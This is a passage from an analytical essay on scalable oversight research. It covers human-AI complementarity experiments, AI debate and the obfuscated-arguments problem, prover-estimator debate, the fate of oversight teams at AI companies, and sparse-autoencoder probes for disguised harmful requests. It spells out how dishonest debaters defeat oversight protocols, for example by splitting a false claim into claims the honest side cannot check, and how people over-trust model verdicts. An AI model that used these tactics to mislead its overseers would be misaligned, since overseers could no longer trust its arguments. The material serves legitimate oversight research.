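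Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who only chatted scored 69%, also below the model (p = 0.003). Those who also read the debate scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model or the chat-only group. Telling participants about a possible bonus made no significant difference either.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly. Of these participants, 72 (37.5%) answered it correctly, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. So some people did catch errors, but a more consistent or deliberately deceptive model would give them fewer contradictions to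 find. People who had read the debate did better on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave participants better conditions. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. At the stated rates, their fees came to almost $90,000 before bonuses. Everyone saw an answer written by GPT-4 and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions from the same model to guide their research.

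Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that the group with guidance would answer more questions correctly, end up more confident in the correct answers, and show a larger increase in that confidence. They measured confidence in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a participant gave to the correct answer. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48.

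| Measure | With guidance | Without guidance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Final log-odds on the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

None of the predictions held. In the first wave of 67 recruits, the group with guidance did significantly worse on all three measures. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, after the researchers had changed the instructions and added $15 for each correct answer.

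On average, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it online, even when it was wrong, though their confidence grew less in those cases. Many treated the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The guidance was also mediocre. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. The null result may therefore reflect poor guidance as much as a flaw in the idea of guiding people's research.

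Ten more people worked with web search and no AI, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. GPT-4's answers may therefore have added nothing to ordinary research, though the group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research would have scored 75%, slightly more than any of the three groups averaged.

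Recchia and colleagues wrote that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They had tested two simple forms of help, neither of them a multi-turn debate, on two-option questions. Their experiments are more useful as a warning about positive results. In the first, people improved by 16 points with the model's help but would have done better by agreeing with it every time.

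### Evidence helps fact-checkers more than verdicts do

The success on the reading task suggests that people benefit when a model gives them something to check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from real chatbot answers. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

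The researchers first divided the work between the AI and people, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the human vote otherwise. On the 280 sentences that went to the human vote, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, which brought the combination to 89.3% accuracy overall. The AI's confidence score determined when to use the human vote, so this gain didn't require anyone to catch the AI in an error.

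They then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output on the doubtful sentences. Only the version with just search results and selected quotations reliably improved on working alone, raising individual raters' accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the AI's confidence didn't solve this problem. With only search results and quotations, raters improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

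Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, showing raters two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Raters did not over-trust these outputs, but they were no more accurate than without help. They had twice as much text to read as in any other condition and may have ignored much of it.

The combined system reached 91.3% when raters had quotations for the doubtful sentences, up from 89.3% with unaided raters. But many of the raters with quotations had practised in earlier rounds and the unaided raters had not, so some of the gain may have come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, quotations gave no significant benefit, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of DeepMind's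 safety team write that AI-generated evidence "helps a lot", while reasoning and confidence can lead to overtrust. They don't mention the possible effect of practice, and the later round supports only their warning about overtrust.

Rishub Jain has since led two studies outside DeepMind that cover a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. On a test set of 122 questions, that lead is less than one question. The gain came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not become significantly better at spotting wrong ones. The researchers also tried splitting questions into parts and giving people the parts the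 model was unsure about. This helped on reading questions but made no difference to detecting deception, which is closer to what safety researchers need.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. On 12.7% of the items, unaided groups of three people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong, so human judgement could have added a lot. Showing people three possible answers from Sonnet removed much of this benefit. They were then right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people seldom picked the right one, even though the list was in random order and did not show which answer ranked first.

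### How the comparison can create or remove a success

The table shows each result as a gain over people alone, a gain over the model alone, and a change in people's accuracy on the items the model got wrong. All figures are in percentage points, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Help people received | Over people alone | Over the model alone | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
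| Chat, exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | +18 | +10 | – |
| Chat, timed reading (Bowman and colleagues) | +28 | +10 | – |
| Chat, law, surgery and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | +16 | −4 | – |
| Quotations, doubtful sentences (Jain and colleagues) | +6 | +13 | +3, not significant |
| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | +10 | +1 | +5, not significant |
| Three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | −1 | −4 | −16 |
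| Questions split into parts (Shi and colleagues) | +2 | +1 | −14 |

Six of the seven look like successes when compared with people working alone, the easiest comparison to win because the model usually knows more than they do. The last row is the most worrying. People who received questions in parts did slightly better overall than both unaided people and the model, Gemini, so the method would have looked like a success if only overall accuracy had been reported. But where Gemini was wrong, they were right far less often than unaided people. A developer who trained a model on their judgements would reward more of its mistakes. Shi and colleagues did not treat the differences between groups of raters as proven effects of the help, but the same pattern appeared with both methods.

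The measured gain also depends on how well the model scores alone. Bowman's participants scored 18 points higher than the model's direct answers to the exam questions, but only ten points higher than its best of 20 attempts at reasoning. A team can therefore inflate its gain by putting little effort into eliciting good answers from the model alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports the advisers' own accuracy beside the judges', so readers can see whether the judge would have done better to copy an adviser.

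Debate results also depend on the comparison. In the October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy to 57.6% and assigned consultancy did not help. But two of the model judges could answer about 85% of the same questions correctly unaided, and the model that did the debating is generally stronger than both. If it had given people its own answer, those who believed it would probably have scored far above 57.6%. When Recchia and colleagues published their results, they knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. Carro and colleagues did not run that comparison.

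Open consultancy isn't always the fairer test. People who accept everything a model says will do well while the model is honest, but they have no protection if it stops being honest. A developer who wants more accurate labels from a trusted model needs the open version, but one worried about a deceptive model should care more about how many errors people catch and about the assigned version, which tests whether people can resist a persuasive false case.

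### What a positive result must beat

Before expanding an agenda, a funder should ask for a comparison between the human-model pair and whichever member does better alone under good conditions. Those conditions include a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, and practice and ordinary tools, such as web search, for the people. Shi and colleagues also argue for measuring gains over the better single source.

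The method should then beat the score that deference alone would produce. Researchers can calculate this score with almost no extra work if they record each participant's answer and confidence before showing them any of the model's output. For each question, they keep the participant's answer if the participant's confidence was above a cutoff, and otherwise use the model's answer. They choose the cutoff using a separate set of questions. In the invented example, deference alone scores 76, so a method that scored 77 would have added only one point, even though it would appear to beat the model by 17.

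People using the method should also correct more of the model's errors than they would unaided, without overturning so many of its correct answers that the gain is lost. Overall accuracy can't show this, because a capable model makes few errors, so correcting them has little effect on the average. Researchers may need to include extra questions that the model gets wrong, and should not tell participants how many there are.

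Finally, the advantage should persist with a stronger model. If a pair's lead comes from deference, it should shrink roughly as fast as k × (1 − m) predicts when a stronger model answers the same questions. If people are detecting errors, they should still catch a similar share of the stronger model's mistakes, including on questions they could not have answered themselves. Repeating the experiment once with a stronger model would often distinguish these explanations, and would cost much less than expanding the programme. If a pair outperforms only unaided people, that justifies funding the repetition, but not yet a larger team.

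## Can an experiment rule out an agenda? The case of obfuscated arguments

In 2019 a small team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. The main result was that debaters could argue for wrong answers in a way the team could not find a rule to stop. This made many researchers less hopeful about debate, and researchers still disagree about whether it should have.

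### Repairing debate one flaw at a time

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* that they first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them with baselines. They changed the plan when debates proved unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Their new target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. This is much harder than beating a baseline, but a team can quickly see when it is falling short.

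They also defined success as having debate rules that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest debaters they could find. If debate failed, they ideally wanted a clear explanation of why it can't work for some class of questions, but a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably won on it would also count as a result.

The team ran debates, looked for the tactic that had let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to block it.

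| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Each side lists separate claims and objections, and the next round covers only one of them |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can make the next round about whether the claims support the answer |
| Switching between two meanings of a vague term | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued |
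| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next topic costs a few points |
| Claiming to be 99.99% sure when the true chance is 98% | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

In the ice debates, for example, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one claim and the ice plus the air bubble in another. A copy of the debater that doesn't know which claim is under attack can't choose the more convenient meaning. A funder who dropped debate after the early free-text trials would have been reacting to flaws that new rules could address.

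### An error that neither side can find

Barnes ran into an early form of the remaining problem while arguing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirted further, and she couldn't say where that argument went wrong.

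*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a number made by multiplying two very large primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater insists that it is prime and splits this into two claims: it has no factor below some number X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but could only find out which by factoring the number. If they guess, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two again. If each guess has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that the chosen range still contains a factor after 20 rounds is about one in a million. The judge ends up looking at a small claim that is almost certainly true, and rules for the wrong side.

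Saying that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help the honest debater, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Any step the judge checks will be true in the correct argument and almost always true in the flawed one. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge has to trust a long argument until someone finds an error, but many honest arguments lose if the judge has to distrust it.

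Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would cause real trouble, because a proof that the primality test works is much shorter than a search for factors, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge of this. The physics debates lacked this difference in length, because honest arguments were also long. In some cases, debaters had made around 30 claims before setting out even half of the argument. Judges often had to be 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. To see why, suppose a conclusion is true only if 30 independent claims are all true. A judge who is 96% sure of each claim should give the conclusion only a 29% chance, and one who is 99% sure of each should give it 74%.

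They also gave a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Repeating the step on both claims gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

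### How much the experiments established

As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples for three. In April 2021 Barnes said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that the team had written a number of these arguments and looked them over, but that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". She was pessimistic herself but didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. Nobody had systematically given the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the errors. It was also less clear how much obfuscation helped in free-text debates, because dishonest debaters had easier tricks there.

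Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate might require an impossible amount of computation. The experiments showed that people could often create such situations in ordinary language, and that the resulting arguments looked much like honest ones. This is useful to know even without a measured success rate, because one convincing example is enough to show that a set of rules has a flaw.

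The broader conclusion came from reasoning about computation. Irving and colleagues had proved that a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters were perfect and had unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. Barnes and Christiano argued that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search in full for a single error, or if it fails only when many steps are wrong, so that checking a few steps at random would probably expose an error.

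The team believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind. They also thought the problem affected other ways of breaking tasks down, including iterated amplification. In that method, a model learns to imitate a person who answers a hard question by having copies of an earlier model answer parts of it. Someone might split the question into parts the model can't answer, and nobody could tell this from a good split without checking all of it. These arguments are plausible, but the team's evidence came from a handful of physics puzzles, which can't show how many important decisions are affected.

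### Two reactions

Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hopes "overly optimistic". Barnes told Filan that the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping", and by then she had stopped working on it. A related problem, she said, was that experts often trust a rule of thumb because it has worked in hundreds of cases, and no step-by-step argument of manageable length can justify that to a layperson. She and Christiano were exploring a method for such knowledge, imitative generalisation, which searches for written rules that people find plausible and that fit the data. She said they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work.

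Leike took a different view in 2023. He wrote that he didn't understand why many people had changed their minds so much, because there had never been good reason to believe that debate, amplification and similar methods would scale indefinitely. He also didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while on alignment research tasks, which were among those he cared about most.

Leike did not deny that the limit exists. His reply is a good answer to anyone who would drop debate because it can't supervise everything. His claim about alignment research is weaker, because it was a forecast and he cited no test of it. An argument that a new training method is safe could easily have many steps, an error in any of which would ruin it. His forecast also covered only "a while", and three years have passed.

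### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make debaters write out their whole argument so that a judge can check any step. But this gives up the main attraction of debate, which is settling a large argument by examining a small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that attraction in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, only has to give sensible probabilities and doesn't have to find her error.

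1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob estimates how likely each is to be true and how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, where she breaks it down in turn.
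4. In each round, the scoring rule compares Bob's estimates for the new subclaims with his earlier estimate for the claim they support. If they disagree in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and Bob loses them. If they disagree in the other direction, Bob gains.
5. In the last round, a human judge rules on one small claim, and the scoring rule compares Bob's estimate with the ruling.

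Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her answer to be right, and both players know that one is false but not which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and her answer a 0% chance. To gain points, Alice has to show that a particular estimate is too high or too low. If she bets that a 90% estimate is too low and the judge rules on that subclaim, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. Her average gain is therefore zero, and Bob defeats the obfuscated argument without finding the false subclaim.

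An honest Alice needs protection from a Bob who doubts everything. Points are worth more in later rounds, so if Bob lies early, he loses more than he gained when the judge's ruling or his own later estimates expose him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. First, if Alice is honest and can break her answer down suitably, she can secure a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can cap her average reward at a level that depends on how often her answers are correct. Training that reaches the right equilibrium should therefore make her answer almost all questions correctly.

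The guarantees assume that Alice, when she is honest, knows the answers to the subclaims she uses. They also assume that Bob has access to much the same knowledge as Alice, which is reasonable if they are copies of one model but not if she is much stronger. "Comparable" computing power is a generous description, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

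The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find it works has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100. If honest Alice has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects her correct answer. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice without it.

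The proof needs these conditions to hold almost without exception. With ρ = 4 and five levels of breakdown, it guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if the stability and knowledge assumptions each fail on no more than about two questions in a million. Training might work under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that it would. Proofs can also be wrong, and the paper's first version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it in a revision dated July 2026.

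### The dispute over what the theorem changed

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes said the technical work was impressive but should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break tasks down. She said the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020 and the paper's title was a bit misleading. She thought the problem had always been how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that anyone could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

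Jacob Pfau, then at UK AISI, questioned this. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their views significantly on learning that such arguments threatened only the usefulness of debate, not its safety. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, though he had co-authored the protocol. The announcement acknowledged that the work left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

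Barnes's view is more relevant to deciding what to fund next. If the protocol rejected most correct answers to hard questions, developers would still need another way to supervise that work, even though Pfau is right that rejecting a correct answer is much better than accepting a false one. The 2026 correction doesn't affect Barnes's point, since long proofs that need every step remain unstable under the new definition.

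Researchers could measure how often honest debaters can find a stable argument. Barnes suggested that the debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim. Irving said that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, so good scores in them offer little reassurance. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and she wanted debate to be held to a standard of very high reliability instead of a statistically significant lead over a baseline. Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. Debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

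### What it takes to rule something out

The most rigorous negative result so far came in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice again breaks down her claim. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim for the next round. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her, but most do not, at least a quarter of her supporting papers must be bad, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would remove her majority, so his chance may be as low as one in 50. Over three rounds, these chances shrink to one in 64 and one in 125,000.

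Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but can't rely on any pattern in them. The proof covers even protocols nobody has invented yet, and it identifies the assumption researchers would have to drop to make progress.

A limit without such a proof may apply to only one protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that their guarantees could hold only on average across questions. Four of them then developed the 2026 protocol, which has guarantees for every individual question in the same class.

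To rule out an approach, researchers need to show that the failure survives better implementations, explain why it must, and say which tasks it affects. The OpenAI team did part of this. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after several rule changes, but the team had not tested whether outside experts or trained models could find the errors. The team's explanation was informal, though the later proof supports much of it. The team also said that the problem affects large, fragile arguments whose errors the debaters can't locate, but not how often such arguments arise in the tasks that matter. By comparison, Guan and Hou's failure to train small models in prover-estimator debate rules out very little, because the models could barely follow the protocol.

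Because a protocol is a fixed set of rules, a dishonest strategy that reliably beats it is enough to rule it out, even without a theorem. Ruling out an agenda requires more, because researchers can change the rules. It takes an argument that covers every version they might reasonably try. Even after the 2026 proof, researchers could use debate only for questions with plenty of independent evidence, or look for patterns in human judgement that a protocol could exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical steps and using debate for the rest.

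In December 2020, a funder therefore had good reason to stop paying for a protocol meant to verify any claim that has a human-understandable argument, but not to drop debate altogether. A team that wants to continue should say which of the remaining options it is pursuing and what share of important tasks that option could cover. If honest debaters have stable arguments for only a few per cent of those tasks, a funder could reasonably decide that the agenda is not worth the cost, even though nobody has ruled it out.

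## What decided the fate of oversight programmes at AI companies

OpenAI appears never to have announced a decision about debate after the physics experiments. The work ended as the people doing it moved on. Irving had already gone to DeepMind, Christiano left in January 2021 to work on theory, and Barnes had stopped working on debate by April 2021. Obfuscated arguments had clearly made Barnes and Christiano less hopeful about debate, but there is no public record of whether OpenAI would have kept funding the research if they had wanted to continue.

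Their successor, Jan Leike, joined OpenAI in early 2021 and had different interests. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he had spent the previous four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the next system. The result of the human studies, the departures and the change of leader all came within about a year, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

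### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI made oversight research part of a much larger programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead a new team with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then.

The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and run it on a huge scale. To train the system, the team would use AI to help with evaluation and study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. It would then search the system for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods detected them.

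OpenAI's plan had a deadline and a demanding standard of success, which was to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. It had no intermediate tests. OpenAI expected its priorities to change as it learned more, but did not say which results would lead it to expand one part of the programme or drop another.

The team's best-known result came five months later, when Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels often outperformed those weaker models. An encouraging first result is normally a reason to fund the next experiment, even if the result has known gaps.

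### Why OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About half a dozen people familiar with its work said the team had never received anything close to the promised share of computing power (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its computing power came through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share had been about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

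The promise was also badly defined. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in 2023 and 2024 without breaking the promise, and because it closed the team so early, nobody can know whether it would have provided the rest.

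Most of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start.

When Leike resigned, he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until he "reached a breaking point" (CNN, 2024). He said that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models.

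OpenAI told CNN that moving the team's members into its other research groups would help it meet the same objectives. It said the moves had begun in the preceding weeks, so the closure may have been under way before either leader announced his departure. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a joint reply, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, emphasised rigorous testing and learning from models under development. They cited no result to support this view of which research is worthwhile.

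Nobody on either side cited a failed experiment. If a fight over computing power would have ended the team whether or not its methods worked, then its closure is not evidence about those methods, and neither is the absence of any results it could not produce for lack of hardware. Leike continued the agenda at Anthropic, which he joined later that month, saying his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research.

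### Reorganisations at OpenAI since 2024

More people left, and by August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had gone, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The company has since reorganised its safety work several times, though not all of these changes affected oversight research.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was not running oversight experiments, so no oversight result could have played a part in its closure. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team existed to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team "a support function" for explaining that mission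 and attributed the closure to routine reorganisation.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in a new role as vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in less than two years. A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies closing the team and says the work continues under senior researchers who report to its head of safety, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Preparedness measured dangerous abilities, so its fate has little bearing on whether debate or weak-to-strong supervision works.

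OpenAI still does oversight research, but the work is now closer to its products. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that builds systems to review code and monitor the actions of Codex, the company's coding agent. The team also studies longer-term questions about supervising more intelligent systems and tries to train future models on what the monitoring finds. Its projects typically last three to six months. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to UK AISI's Alignment Project, it said that much of its internal alignment effort goes into methods that can keep pace with more capable models. This is a real investment in oversight, but researchers who have to deliver working systems every few months will probably favour methods that help with today's agents. Nobody at OpenAI has publicly said that debate did worse than monitoring in a comparison.

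### What happened to debate at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2023 project ended with a recommendation to continue and a plan to test a trained judge on new tasks, but Anthropic appears not to have published such a study. Some of the people involved kept working on debate. Radhakrishnan and Bowman both co-authored Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper, which found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The 2023 project had not found this effect, and the new result might have been a reason to expand the work.

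Anthropic's researchers have since turned to other approaches in their published work. Bowman's 2025 post relied mainly on audits. The company's best-known oversight result of 2026 came from AI agents working on weak-to-strong supervision. That subject fits the programme Leike brought with him, so his arrival may have influenced the choice more than any debate score did.

Anthropic has not publicly announced that it has dropped debate, and there is no documented reason for the lack of further reports. The company may have absorbed the useful parts into how it trains models, or it may have unpublished experiments. It may also have found that debate did not justify the resources it required. Outsiders can conclude only that debate is no longer a prominent part of Anthropic's published work. They can't treat the lack of reports as a null result, because a company that had found a useful training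 method would also have commercial reasons to say little about it.

### Google DeepMind kept debate and added work on current models

Google DeepMind also had mixed results, and its response is better documented. After their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues suggested that debate might work better if the models were trained for it. Two years later, Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the work of DeepMind's "amplified oversight" (scalable oversight) team, and a growing share of it, was going into experiments on various forms of debate. None of those experiments had been published yet.

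Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study of debate in training is probably part of this work, since Shah and Farquhar do not mention it. If so, the team responded to a disappointing result as a funder would hope, by naming the condition that might have caused it and then testing that condition. The gain was small but steady, which seems enough to justify more experiments of that kind.

The team also has a partial alternative in case overseers remain unable to spot bad behaviour. It trains a model to choose each step for the approval that step gets, without rewarding the model for later outcomes. The model therefore has no incentive to set up a trick over several steps, even one the overseer would never have noticed. The overseer can still approve a step because it looks useful for a long plan.

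DeepMind's safety team used to prefer methods that might work on superintelligence. It avoided the everyday problems of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. A newer group within it, Deep Alignment, looks for projects whose benefits are likely to carry over to later systems, and works with the Gemini teams to put them into production. For example, it has studied how different stages of training affect Gemini's safety and why simple filters on training data fail.

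Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. They think progress on current models would transfer to the first systems that could greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. Choices made now may also affect later models, such as whether their written reasoning stays readable. And if timelines are short, Gemini models in the near future could be driving AI research, so those would be the models that need to be aligned.

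No oversight experiment appears among these reasons. The change came from a new forecast about which systems matter, and better or worse results from debate would not have affected it. DeepMind could test the first reason by recording which safety improvements to one Gemini model survive in the next two, and how much work each needed. If most had to be redone from scratch, working on current models would look much less valuable as preparation for later ones. DeepMind has not said how it divides staff or computing between the two groups, so outsiders can't tell whether the new work took resources from debate.

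### Why the results on sparse autoencoders were decisive

DeepMind has also cut back a large research investment in sparse autoencoders, mainly because of the results. Sparse autoencoders are a method in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Each is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each item, called a latent, would match a concept people could understand. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

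Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare the latents with, so in early 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the method was useful for a practical task. They reasoned that if it would one day help people detect deception, it should already let them do something new. They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, even when the request is disguised.

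The researchers compared two kinds of detector, or "probe". One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, using the model's raw internal activity. The other could use only a few of the autoencoder's latents. They trained both on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks that were not in the training set. They expected the latent-based probe to do better on the test prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

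Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring about 0.999 on a scale where 1 means it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

The team then checked whether their implementation was at fault. The original autoencoders had not been trained on a chat model's own conversations, so the team retrained them on some. This closed only about half the gap, and several variations on the retraining made little further difference. The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data: only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have identified them without detecting harm. Fixing this probably helped the linear probes too, which made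 the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But other researchers had found such flaws with simpler tools.

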